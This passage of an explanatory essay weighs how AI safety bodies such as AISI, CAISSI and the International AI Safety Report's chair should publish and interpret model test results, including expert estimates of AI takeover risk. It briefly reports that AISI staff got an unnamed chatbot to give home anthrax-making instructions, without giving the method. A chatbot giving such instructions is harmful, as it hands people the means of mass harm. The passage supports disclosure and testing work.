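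Christiano stressed in that interview that he was speaking as a private citizen and that few people shared his view. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, still identified him by his board seat, and it changed his number. The article quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". His September estimate of 4 percent already fits that description, because 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. He may well have become more worried, since he cited hundreds of new mathematical results by AI systems. But a reader who compared 4 percent with the headline's 10 percent would think he had measured an increase.

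When Christiano moved to a company's board, he gained a large audience and CAISSI lost his help with every model it evaluates. He had published little in the years before, according to Wiblin. The public would have been better served if CAISSI had been able to publish its evidence while he worked there.

### How firms and authorities write about AI

Christiano's caution in office may be typical of public bodies, a question that one study has examined. In 2020 and 2021 the European Commission asked for opinions on its planned AI law. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used 348 responses that included both free text and survey answers. A language model scored how much concern each text expressed about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can find out why an AI system reached a decision). The study then compared these scores with the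 concern the same respondents reported in the survey.

Business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in their survey answers (a gap of +1.00 on a standardised scale), while public authorities sounded less worried in their texts (−0.70). Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that companies may gain by sounding responsible, while authorities may hold back for fear of seeming alarmist or hostile to business.

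This result is too weak to base a policy on. There were only 15 public authorities, and the true gap for them could plausibly be anywhere from −1.32 to −0.07. When the researchers compared the groups in pairs, only the business associations stood out reliably. The standardised scale also makes the average gap zero, so some groups had to come out negative. The result for authorities means that their texts ranked lower among all the texts than their survey answers did among all the answers, not that they hid their fears.

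The scores are also doubtful, which is the study's main subject. The language model gave almost identical scores each time it read the texts, but its safety scores had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers had asked the model whether a text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey asked people how concerned they were. A ministry can write at length about safety without being very concerned, for example because its lawyers expect it to. The study therefore can't show that any respondent was being strategic, as the researchers acknowledge. The responses also date from before ChatGPT.

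These numbers are not a good reason for an AI agency to start sounding more worried. The agency could check itself more simply by having someone compare what its staff tell ministers about a model with what it tells the public.

### Why AI is harder than radon

AISI relies on companies to agree to show it their unreleased models, whereas an environmental agency can measure radon without an owner's permission. The companies do not tell it how they trained the models. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. A company that disliked such publicity could delay or refuse AISI's access to its next model.

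A company's support can also make an assessment body look biased. OpenAI has lobbied for CAISSI to have more money and responsibility. If CAISSI publishes a favourable report on an OpenAI model, sceptics will point to that lobbying. An assessment body can protect itself by settling the terms before it sees a model. The terms should let the company correct errors and publish a reply, but not veto the result. If a company refuses them, the body should say so publicly.

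Some findings are also dangerous to publish. In May 2026 AISI's staff showed a New York Times reporter how they could get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax at home, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. Naming it would have told terrorists which chatbot to try, but keeping the name secret forever would give the company little reason to fix the fault quickly. A reasonable compromise is to tell the company at once, give it a fixed time to fix the fault, and then publish the model's name and the result but not the method. A body that withholds something should say so and explain roughly why.

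Experts also disagree far more about AI than about radon. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years is not an unreasonable estimate. The researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible way for that to happen soon. But Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, according to *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. An official who starts with the dangers both men recognise will have a stronger case than one who averages their opinions about extinction.

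AI capabilities change so quickly that an accurate report can soon mislead people. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time they used it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that rate, a score is about two-thirds higher after six months. Radon measurements in a house, by contrast, stay useful for years. A statement about an AI model should therefore name the version and the date of the test, and tell readers when the body expects to test again. Assessment bodies should be especially careful with reassurance, because a statement that "models cannot yet do this" goes out of date faster than a warning does.

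National rivalry makes every result look like a win for one side. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Clayton told a newspaper that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). An American official who reports a fault in an American model may be accused of helping China, and if she reports one in a Chinese model, foreigners may not believe her. Rivalry also affects international bodies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of its AI panel over American objections. The most convincing answer is to give models from every country the same tests and publish all the results in the same form.

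### What each may say

Suppose AISI, CAISSI and the chair of the International AI Safety Report all learn that a new model can break into well-protected networks. The table shows how far each could properly go in communicating the risk, given the law, their roles and the likely effect on trust.

| | AISI | CAISSI | The report's chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the test result | Yes. Sharing findings is part of its founding task, but it should withhold methods that would help attackers. | Only if the administration lifts its halt. Publishing results would otherwise suit its role well. | Only results that others have published, because the report summarises research and runs no tests. |
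| Interpret it | Yes, by explaining what the test shows about the model and what it leaves out. | Yes, once it can publish, but in a document without political statements. | Yes. This is the report's purpose, and as chair he should keep to its text. |
| Recommend a measure | Technical advice to developers and testers, yes. It should take proposals for new policy to ministers in private. | Voluntary standards and good practice, yes. Anything wider should go through the Commerce Department. | Not as chair. He may do so as a researcher if he says so each time, preferably not at a launch. |
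| Back a pending bill | No. Ministers decide whether to support a bill, and AISI can explain the evidence to them and to Parliament. | Not in a public campaign. With clearance it can give Congress its views, and it can help correct a bill's wording. | The law allows it, but he would be wise to refrain while he is chair. |

How AISI should communicate risk follows mostly from the duty of British civil servants to leave policy to ministers. If AISI had a separate legal status, it might have more freedom, but it would lose some of its easy access to ministers.

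The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer reported that the bill would also give the centre some protection from political interference. CAISSI's staff know better than anyone what the centre needs, but they would also gain from the bill, so they should answer legislators' questions about costs and duties and leave it to others to praise the bill.

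They also have one way around the halt on publishing that doesn't require a leak. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped. A committee can invite the acting director to explain what CAISSI has tested since June, which results it could safely publish, and who decided against publishing them.

The chair has the most legal freedom of the three and the least formal guidance. Bengio backed the California bill and remained chair, so a chair can evidently support a bill without losing the position. But the report depends on governments that disagree about regulation accepting the same account of the evidence. A chair who campaigns for a bill in one country gives its opponents there, and perhaps their allies elsewhere, an excuse to dismiss that account. A chair who thinks a particular law matters more than the report can hand the report to someone else before campaigning.
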